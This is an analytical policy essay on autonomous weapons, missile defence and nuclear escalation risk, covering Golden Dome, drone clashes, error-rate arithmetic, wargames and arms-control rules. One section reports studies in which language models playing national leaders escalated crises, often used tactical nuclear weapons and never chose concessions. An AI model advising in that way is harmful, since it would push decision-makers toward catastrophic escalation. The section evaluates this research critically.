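An interceptor that destroys a nuclear warhead by ramming it contains no nuclear explosive and kills nobody. It is a conventional weapon that threatens nuclear forces, as a submarine-hunting drone does, but it attacks them after launch. Its owner regards it as defensive, but an opponent has to consider that, if the owner struck first, the interceptor could destroy warheads launched in retaliation.

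The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. If each hits its target half the time and crews fire four at each warhead, they can engage 11 warheads and stop about ten. This would make little difference to an attack with 300 warheads, since about 290 would get through. But if an American first strike had already destroyed all but 15, the same interceptors would stop two-thirds of the retaliation and let about five through. Five warheads should still deter almost anyone, but the calculation explains why a state with a few hundred weapons worries about a defence that could not stop its full force.

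Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would add interceptors in orbit. They could attack missiles in the boost phase, while the engines are still burning and before the warheads separate. For a long-range missile, this phase lasts three to five minutes, and the interceptor needs much of that time to reach the missile. A person could at best veto the shot, and more likely would set the rules beforehand and let software fire. An interceptor in low orbit passes any launch site within minutes, so most of the fleet is always out of range of that site, and the system might need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

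No such fleet exists yet. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. The final test, in which a prototype must destroy a missile in flight, is due in 2029, and the Space Force could start buying interceptors in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) gives the summer of 2028 as the goal for a first working version of the whole system and 2035 for completion. The programme has tested its command-and-control software several times and says the tests succeeded, but it has disclosed few details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decision to fire the software would make.

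Cost may limit Golden Dome more than technology does. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that carries out Trump's whole order. Guetlein says the office's estimate is for a different system from the one he is building. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* quotes the office as saying that even the system it priced could not "fully counter a large attack" from Russia or China.

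In September 2026 Guetlein narrowed the priority to defence against smaller states and against a "decapitation" attack on the country's leaders. The second aim could make a crisis safer, because a president who expects to survive the first minutes has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Russia and China will probably give more weight to the later stage, since the 2025 order named "peer" adversaries and a fleet of orbital interceptors could grow. Such interceptors might also be able to hit satellites, including early-warning satellites. Moscow already justifies its Poseidon torpedo as an answer to American missile defences, though these defences could stop only a small part of Russia's arsenal.

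### Autonomous systems that protect nuclear forces

The same technology can make nuclear forces harder to attack, and Stefanick thinks it will help the defender more at sea. Drones that guard submarines near their own coast need neither long range nor stealth. They can recharge at seabed stations, report by cable and use active sonar freely, while an intruder has to stay quiet and carry all its energy. The guard drones can also use simpler software, because they follow known patrol routes in familiar water. For a similar budget, China could probably keep far more drones guarding its missile submarines than the United States could keep hunting those submarines.

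An intruder searching for a submarine also risks being detected. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely in any hour to detect the intruder as the intruder is to detect the submarine, the defender has a 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, chance of making the first detection. If the intruder finds the submarine and starts to trail it, the submarine can lead it past the sensors.

Decoys make it harder for an attacker to know which targets are real. Suppose four submarines and twelve drones that sound like submarines are at sea, and an attacker can strike eight of these contacts but cannot tell which are submarines. Its chance of hitting all four submarines is 8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 × 5/13, or just under 4 per cent. Without the decoys, it would have two weapons for each submarine. A better classifier would improve the attacker's odds, but the defender knows how its own submarines sound and can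 keep adjusting the drones' sound to match.

On land, software that sorts surveillance data could show leaders that an opponent's forces are not preparing to attack, as Horowitz and colleagues suggest. This would weaken the fear on which Premise 3 depends. But the software needs working sensors, and a large warning radar cannot be concealed and must keep transmitting. Guns and jammers can protect it against a few drones. A second radar or a satellite covering the same sector is probably better protection against many, because the sector would still be monitored if one sensor were lost.

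## Escalation between autonomous forces

Drones that hunt submarines and drones that guard them would eventually meet, quite possibly with no human monitoring the encounter. If both can fire without human approval, the fight might be over before commanders on either side know it has started. Several researchers fear that such a clash could escalate into a war that neither government chose, and then into nuclear war.

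### The argument from speed

In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" on the American stock market in 2010. Militaries give machines more freedom to act because a slower force may lose. The machines then react to each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and the damage mounts before people can step in.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagine two hostile drone swarms monitoring each other at close range during a crisis. A swarm that waits might lose its weapons to the first salvo, so both sides have a reason to program theirs to fire at the first sign of attack. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an unexpected move or a simple malfunction could then cause both swarms to fire. Neither side can test how the swarms would interact,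 because that would require the opponent's software.

Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) emphasizes what leaders expect. A government that thinks it could lose a war within hours has more reason to strike first. It also can't easily tell how much autonomy its rival's weapons have, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical. But commanders want weapons they can control, and fear of accidents gives them a reason not to use unreliable ones.

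To end in nuclear use, a clash of this kind would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Rival states deploy autonomous weapons within reach of each other.
2. One of the weapons attacks when its commander did not intend it to.
3. The other side's weapons respond within seconds, and the fighting grows before anyone can stop it.
4. Leaders see the losses but do not know whether the other government ordered the attack.
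5. They order larger attacks, which hit crewed ships, bases or systems that support nuclear forces.
6. One side comes to fear defeat or the loss of its nuclear weapons, and uses them.

Only the third step has to happen at machine speed. The last three involve people and would probably take hours or days. Work on flash wars mostly defends the first three steps. It includes much less on why leaders would treat a clash between machines as grounds for nuclear action, and the argument fails unless they would.

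### The scale of deployment

The first step is becoming more likely. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced details of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead the command, which is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces. It will have powers like those of a military service, and an interim effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for it, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Congress must still approve the command, according to Weeks (2026) in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com.

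The Taiwan Strait may be the most worrying place for autonomous forces to meet, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, has said he wants to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month while the rest of his forces get ready. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes the remark in a discussion of submarine drones.

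Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but people still pilot most of the drones or choose their targets. The war shows that two armies can fight with huge numbers of drones for years without nuclear use. It provides less evidence about what happens when the drones on both sides choose their own targets.

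### Three ways a clash could begin

The simplest cause of escalation is a malfunction or misidentification. A drone's software might mistake a patrol boat for a missile launcher. People make such errors too, but a thousand drones running the same software all share the same flaw.

Two systems can also start a fight when both work as designed. Suppose one side's drones point a targeting radar at anything that comes within 500 metres, and the other side's drones treat a targeting radar as an attack and shoot. Each rule is defensible, but together they turn a close pass into a battle. A harmless version of this interaction occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers let software set their prices for the same biology book. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at 0.998 times. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached $23.7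 million before anyone noticed.

The third cause is misread intent. An attack may be small, but the victim still has to guess who intended it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without authorization from Moscow, and Washington had to judge whether Moscow had ordered it. Autonomous weapons add the possibility that no human intended the attack. A government could truthfully say that its drone malfunctioned, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the victim would have little reason to believe the explanation.

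| Cause | Did the weapons work as designed? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction or misidentification | No | Testing, and limits on where the weapon operates |
| Two sound systems reacting to each other | Yes | Slower or weaker responses, rules that both sides know |
| Misread intent | Either | Fast contact between governments, records of what the weapon did |

These causes can combine. A malfunction may start the shooting, programmed responses may spread it, and confusion about intent may keep leaders from ending it.

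### How often machines would make mistakes

Even a very low error rate can create a considerable risk of a wrongful attack if autonomous weapons meet often. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks in one encounter out of 100,000. If 500 weapons each have one encounter a day, they will have 50,000 encounters in 100 days. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 39 per cent.

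| Encounters | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 500,000 | 99% |

For the chance of at least one error in 50,000 encounters to be 1 per cent, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 5 million. It would be very hard to show that a weapon is that reliable. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 3/*n*. The military would need 300,000 flawless trials to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 15 million to support 1 in 5 million. Simulations can provide that many trials, but a simulated opponent behaves as the designers expect, and a real one may not.

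Software updates make testing even harder, because each substantial change makes earlier trials less relevant. Hegseth wants operators and companies to change autonomous systems in "rapid adaptation cycles".

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because weapons that share software may fail together. Suppose the expected number of wrongful engagements stays at 0.5, but each fault affects ten drones at once. The chance of any incident over the 50,000 encounters then falls from 39 to about 5 per cent. But each incident consists of ten attacks in the same minute, which look much more like a deliberate operation than one stray shot does.

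The calculation also leaves out human error. Frightened human crews also shoot down the wrong aircraft, and nobody has measured their error rate in comparable encounters. Autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes per encounter than crews do and still cause more incidents, because there would be more encounters.

### The stock market crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below its previous close. Much of the drop happened within minutes, and the index recovered most of it within half an hour. American market regulators traced the crash to a fund's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Then a safeguard at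 the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The crash is a good example of sound programs producing a result that none of their owners wanted, but it has serious limits as a model of war. An exchange can halt every trader at once, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No authority can halt two hostile militaries in this way, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

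Other differences make a battle between autonomous forces less dangerous than a market crash. A missile can be fired only once, whereas traders can resell the same contract all day. Weapons also take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to cover ten kilometres, and a trading program could make many thousands of trades in that time.

In a simple model of these limits, each attack provokes an average of *r* new attacks, each round of responses takes 20 seconds, and 400 single-use weapons are within range.

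| New attacks provoked by each attack (*r*) | Average course of the fight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dies out after about 2 attacks in total |
| 0.9 | Dies out after about 10 attacks |
| 1.5 | Uses up all 400 weapons in a little over 4 minutes |
| 2 | Uses up all 400 weapons in under 3 minutes |

The fight stays small if *r* is below 1. If *r* is above 1, the fight grows faster than a commander could follow, but it also ends sooner because the weapons run out. The commander may have no chance to stop it, but he still has to decide whether to send more weapons. The fight could continue without that decision only if the military had already programmed forces elsewhere to join in.

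One side can keep a fight small by restraining only its own weapons. If its weapons answer each attack with 0.4 attacks on average, and the opponent's answer with 2, the fighting shrinks by a fifth every two rounds (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). Expert players in a wargame that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution reached a similar conclusion. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that they favoured new safety protocols for American drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected or broke them. However, restrained weapons would also respond too weakly to a real attack.

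### Would leaders escalate over lost machines?

Governments have usually reacted mildly to the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, compares two incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million American naval drone, and the United States answered with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. But by his own account he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, so the loss of an uncrewed aircraft came fairly close to causing deaths.

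Lin-Greenberg tested the difference in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team played American planners who had 30 minutes to respond to the loss of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over an allied country. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while three lost a similar aircraft whose crew of four died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew would be 1 in 35. Teams that lost a drone joked about it ("Where do you bury the survivors?") but still wanted to respond, mostly through diplomatic protests, escorts or shows of force. They worried that doing nothing would invite an attack on a crewed aircraft.

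In a survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

The drones in these experiments were remotely piloted, each team lost only one, and the opponent had clearly chosen to shoot. All the players were on the American side, and no opposing team could react to their plans. The experiments therefore test the premise in doubt, that people retaliate for lost machines, but not whether people would stay calm after losing hundreds of autonomous weapons in a few minutes for no apparent reason.

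*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, came closer to that situation with a wargame in which players could set how much freedom their systems had. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the settings to signal resolve, which resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". The researchers warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate.

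RAND described the study as exploratory, and a single game cannot separate the effect of speed from the effects of the scenario and the players. The study does show that people who act out the first half of the flash-war argument find it plausible. It is much weaker evidence that a clash between machines would escalate to nuclear use, because it was about conventional crises.

Autonomous weapons could instead make crises safer. Losing a machine kills no crew, so there is less anger and less public pressure to retaliate. A government can also deny or ignore the loss, which is hard to do when the opponent holds a captured pilot. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* suggests that the literature has focused more on risks such as flash wars than on the bargaining advantages AI might bring.

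This argument is strong for isolated incidents. But governments are also tempted to take more chances when they have less to lose, and Lin-Greenberg argues in *Game of Drones* that drones make clashes more frequent as well as less intense. If drones triple the number of clashes, war becomes less likely overall only if the risk per clash falls by more than two-thirds. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response once they weaken a military's ability to operate. A navy that lost most of its drones in ten minutes would have lost part of its defences, and the next attack might kill sailors.

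The risk of nuclear war depends heavily on human decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Given the 39 per cent chance of a wrongful engagement, suppose that one in ten such engagements starts a large fight between machines. If leaders answer one in ten of those fights with major attacks, and one in a hundred of the resulting wars turns nuclear, the overall chance of nuclear war is about 1 in 26,000. In a severe crisis, leaders might answer half the fights with major attacks, and one in ten of the resulting wars might turn nuclear. With the machines performing no worse, the chance would then be about 1 in 500.

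Nuclear use over lost machines alone therefore seems very unlikely. The more plausible danger is that, during a severe crisis, a clash between machines kills people or destroys something a nuclear force depends on. The clash would happen so fast that leaders would have little time to prevent this harm, and little evidence of what the opponent intended when they responded to it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

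Some researchers have studied escalation in wargames where language models play the leaders. The results bear on the risk that leaders or their staffs might one day take advice from such models, but they are not evidence about deployed weapons. The software in an autonomous drone recognises objects and steers, while a language model in a wargame is given a description of a crisis and generates text about what a head of state should do.

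*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It tested five language models in separate simulations, where a single model ran eight fictional countries by choosing from a list of actions. All five showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The models are now long out of date.

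Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the much newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

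At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen, and the opponent never learned that this was unintended. Moves reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. The rule reproduces the problem of misread intent quite well, but the two accidents are not evidence of how often real systems would fail, because they came from a rule Payne wrote.

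The game's rules may also explain much of the nuclear use. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity between the two actions, and a side could win the game by gaining enough territory. A player trying to win always had a reason to go one step further than its opponent. Real leaders cannot be sure that the side willing to do more damage will win. Payne also cautions that, with only 21 games, not all his findings are statistically robust.

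*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, presents a small challenge to these results. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the instructions told one state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

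League and Dawson also let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they ran each version only a few times, so this was not a replication. They say they cannot tell which change mattered. Other researchers blame the training texts, which contain much Cold War writing about threats and little about backing down. League and Dawson propose to settle the question with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately. That would cost little by the standards of military research. Until someone does it, the 95 per cent figure is evidence about Payne's game at least as much as about the models that played it.

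## Rules for autonomous weapons and for nuclear command

Several governments have promised that a human will decide whether to use their nuclear weapons. They discuss autonomous weapons separately, in Geneva, under a treaty that covers only conventional arms. The nuclear promises cover a state's own nuclear weapons and the Geneva talks are mostly about protecting civilians, so a conventional drone could destroy another country's nuclear warning radar without violating the promises or rules for protecting civilians.

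### The Geneva talks

Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

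Until 2026 a group of government experts had a mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech by a Dutch diplomat. The mandate did not let them decide whether these elements would end up in a treaty or in voluntary guidelines.

The experts made some progress on the definition. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. It drops the "and/or" that made the previous year's draft so broad. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United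 Nations (2026) transcript.

The parties considered binding rules at a review conference in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, Khaama Press reports. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

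The conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

The new mandate is an advance on the old one because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. But the parties must still approve the result by consensus, so any government that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them in 2028. No such government has made a commitment about what the instrument will contain.

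### Who wants binding rules

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, proposes similar rules and would also ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control.

Most governments want negotiations on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The Assembly and its committees decide by majority, so a few opponents can't block a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding. Supporters can therefore easily pass a resolution in New York without getting a negotiating mandate in Geneva.

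The United States has hardened its position on autonomous weapons. It did not vote against the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on them, which passed by 166 votes to 3. On 1 December 2025 it voted against a similar resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. That resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

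The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that autumn. According to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), American diplomats said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This is an objection to international control of AI in general, not a specific argument against a narrow rule, such as one on autonomous weapons that target people.

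Russia and the United States have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons. That law applies to these weapons and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Supporters of a treaty reply that following these rules requires someone to foresee what an attack will hit, which the user of an autonomous weapon often cannot do.

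China's position is harder to classify. It abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. It supports banning "unacceptable" ones, but its definition is so narrow that the ban would prohibit little.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, without the opponents. Some observers and former military officials favour this, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Campaigners and friendly governments used this approach for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

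A treaty of this kind could still save many civilians in other countries' wars. It would do much less to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation, because the states whose autonomous weapons are most likely to meet near nuclear forces would probably not join. It might help a little, though, since a state without nuclear weapons can also attack a nuclear power's warning system, as Ukraine did in 2024.

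### Pledges of human control over nuclear use

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in 2022, promising "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers early warning, attack assessment and the president's briefing, while "executing" covers the steps from the order to the launch. Targeting probably counts too, because planners prepare the options a president chooses from.

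The pledges' main weakness is that each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. "Involvement" could also mean that an officer approves whatever the software reports. None of the pledges specifies how much time or independent information this officer must have.

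On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on narrower wording, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A state could fully automate its warning, assessment and targeting and still keep this promise, provided a person gave the final order. China probably preferred the narrower wording. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 governments had endorsed a blueprint that largely repeated the 2022 wording, but China had not.

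Automated retaliation shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose a leader switches on a system that will launch by itself if its sensors detect nuclear explosions and it loses contact with the capital. He could claim to have kept the Biden-Xi promise because he made the decision when he turned the system on, but he could hardly claim to have kept the 2022 one, since a machine would both inform the decision and carry it out.

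In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which covers much more than the launch decision. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

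What this covers depends partly on how the term NC3 is translated. Su and colleagues point out that the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning, while in China the term mainly means the software of technical command systems. A warning satellite is therefore clearly part of NC3 under the American definition, but perhaps not under the Chinese one.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution. China must therefore have abstained.

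These votes are weak evidence that the opponents want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain and France voted against a text whose preamble cites their own pledge of human control. They may have objected to the text's references to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or to the idea that non-nuclear states could make demands about how others command their weapons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also names the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's limits.

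Russia has made no pledge comparable to the American ones. Its published doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president, and Saltini found that all five original nuclear powers endorse keeping humans in the loop. But Russia probably still has Perimeter, its partly automated retaliation system, which would give it a reason to avoid a precisely worded pledge.

Such differences are also hard to settle through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

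### American law and the 2026 memorandum

In the defence authorization act for 2025, the yearly law on military policy, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This statement of policy creates no approval procedure or penalty, and it does not mention the analysis on which the president bases the decision.

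The Biden administration had issued a stricter rule two months earlier, in a framework on the use of AI published alongside its National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024. The framework's list of forbidden uses included removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This turned the 2022 pledge into an instruction to American agencies.

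President Trump's NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that also ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons, appears to have ended the framework's bar on removing humans. The White House says the memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and "associated guidance", and the framework was part of that guidance.

Nobody has explained the repeal as a change in nuclear policy. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* justifies the repeal with complaints about "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. The nuclear prohibition may have been dropped only because everything else in the earlier policy was repealed too.

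The memorandum ordered a classified annex and a new policy for AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September 2026. Either could replace the earlier prohibition with a similar one, but the public does not know whether either does.

Some protection remains in any case, because a presidential memorandum cannot repeal the 2025 act and NSPM-11 itself requires AI to respect the chain of command. The memorandum defines that chain as a "succession of individuals", which would not include a computer that ordered a launch. It also requires AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but this would permit a human on the loop rather than in it.

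The repeal therefore probably matters least for the launch decision, which other rules still protect, and most for warning and advice. Software that assessed an attack without human review would have violated the framework if the assessment was critical to the president's decision. Few if any published American rules would clearly prohibit it now, although the Pentagon's internal procedures may.

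The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defense authorization act for 2027 on 10 June 2026. Liang reports that the draft would categorically ban autonomy and AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee did not adopt a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier.

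One practical reason to leave targeting out of a ban is that computers have matched warheads to targets for decades, so loose wording might cover ordinary planning software. But a president with seven minutes to decide can choose only among the options he is given, and software that wrote those options would shape the decision even though he made it. A narrower rule could allow software to do calculations but require people to choose the targets and be able to explain each choice.

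The launch ban is in a committee draft, which cannot become law unless both chambers pass the same text. It is unclear whether the final bill includes the ban.

| Text | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Targeting | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Probably, if "critical" | Political promise |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Political promise |
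| Framework under NSM-25, 2024 | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Probably, if "critical" | Instruction to US agencies, now rescinded |
| US authorization act for 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | Not directly | Not directly | Statement of policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes, if part of NC3 | Yes, if part of NC3 | Not binding |
| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Yes | No | No | Binding if enacted |

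### A radar, an interceptor and a dual-capable missile

The Geneva draft would cover a loitering drone that searches an area for radar signals and destroys a nuclear warning radar, because the drone identifies, selects and engages its target without a human. The rules the Red Cross proposes would probably still allow the attack, because the drone targets equipment rather than people and its operators can limit where and how long it searches.

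Humanitarian law wouldn't forbid the attack either, because a military radar is a lawful target. A military lawyer has to weigh the civilians whom the attack might kill, but could hardly estimate the chance that the victim's government will misread it and start a nuclear war. The nuclear pledges do not apply, since the attacker uses no nuclear weapon. The victim's leader remains in full control of his own weapons but has one fewer source of warning. A drone that flies to stored coordinates instead would do the same damage, but it isn't autonomous, so the Geneva rules would not apply to it.

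An automated interceptor that rams nuclear warheads in flight appears to fit the description in the Geneva draft, because software picks the target and fires. But it kills nobody, so its status as a *lethal* autonomous weapon is debatable. Few governments would want to restrict a defensive weapon anyway. How much interceptors threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate depends on their number and quality, and neither set of rules limits these.

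The answer changes if the interceptor carries a nuclear warhead, as those around Moscow reportedly do. Letting software fire such an interceptor would leave the decision to use a nuclear weapon to a machine, even though the weapon would explode above its owner's territory. The Senate draft would forbid the United States from doing this, but the Geneva talks could not address it because the Convention covers only conventional arms.

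The rules for a dual-capable missile depend on its warhead, which outsiders cannot see. The pledges apply if the warhead is nuclear. If it is conventional and software chose the target and ordered the launch, the Geneva rules might apply, provided that the software and the missile count as one system. The danger is that an opponent could mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Even the Senate's categorical ban would allow software to launch such a missile, because it is not a nuclear weapon.

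In all these cases, the gap exists because the rules classify an attack by the type of weapon and who controls it, while the risk of escalation depends on what the attack does, or appears to do, to the victim's nuclear forces.

### Keeping weapons away from nuclear forces

The most direct remedy is a promise not to attack objects such as warning radars, early-warning satellites and nuclear command posts. It should cover every kind of weapon, because a weapon needs little autonomy to destroy a radar at a known location. Autonomous weapons need an additional rule because their operators may not know what the weapons will find. Militaries could program them to stay out of zones around these sites.

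Forbidden zones around fixed sites would take up little land. If a country as large as Russia had ten warning radars, each with a zone of 50 kilometres in every direction, the zones would cover about 79,000 square kilometres, less than half of one per cent of the country. The owner might abuse the zones by parking air defences or bombers inside, so the agreement would have to forbid that. A drone that relies on satellite navigation could enter a zone by mistake if someone jams or fakes the signal.

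Missile submarines are much harder to protect in this way, because a state that declared a zone around them would reveal roughly where they are. Russia could accept this more easily than the United States, because it already keeps many of its missile submarines in protected waters near home. A ban on uncrewed vessels near the Russian coast would therefore restrict American forces more than Russian ones, and the United States would probably want something in return.

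Two agreements offer precedents, though neither bound China. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. New START, which has expired, forbade interference with the satellites each side used to verify the treaty.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems would address the cause of the problem. A state could keep its nuclear and conventional missiles at different bases, or build satellites used only for nuclear warning. An opponent could then fight a conventional war without accidentally attacking the nuclear forces.

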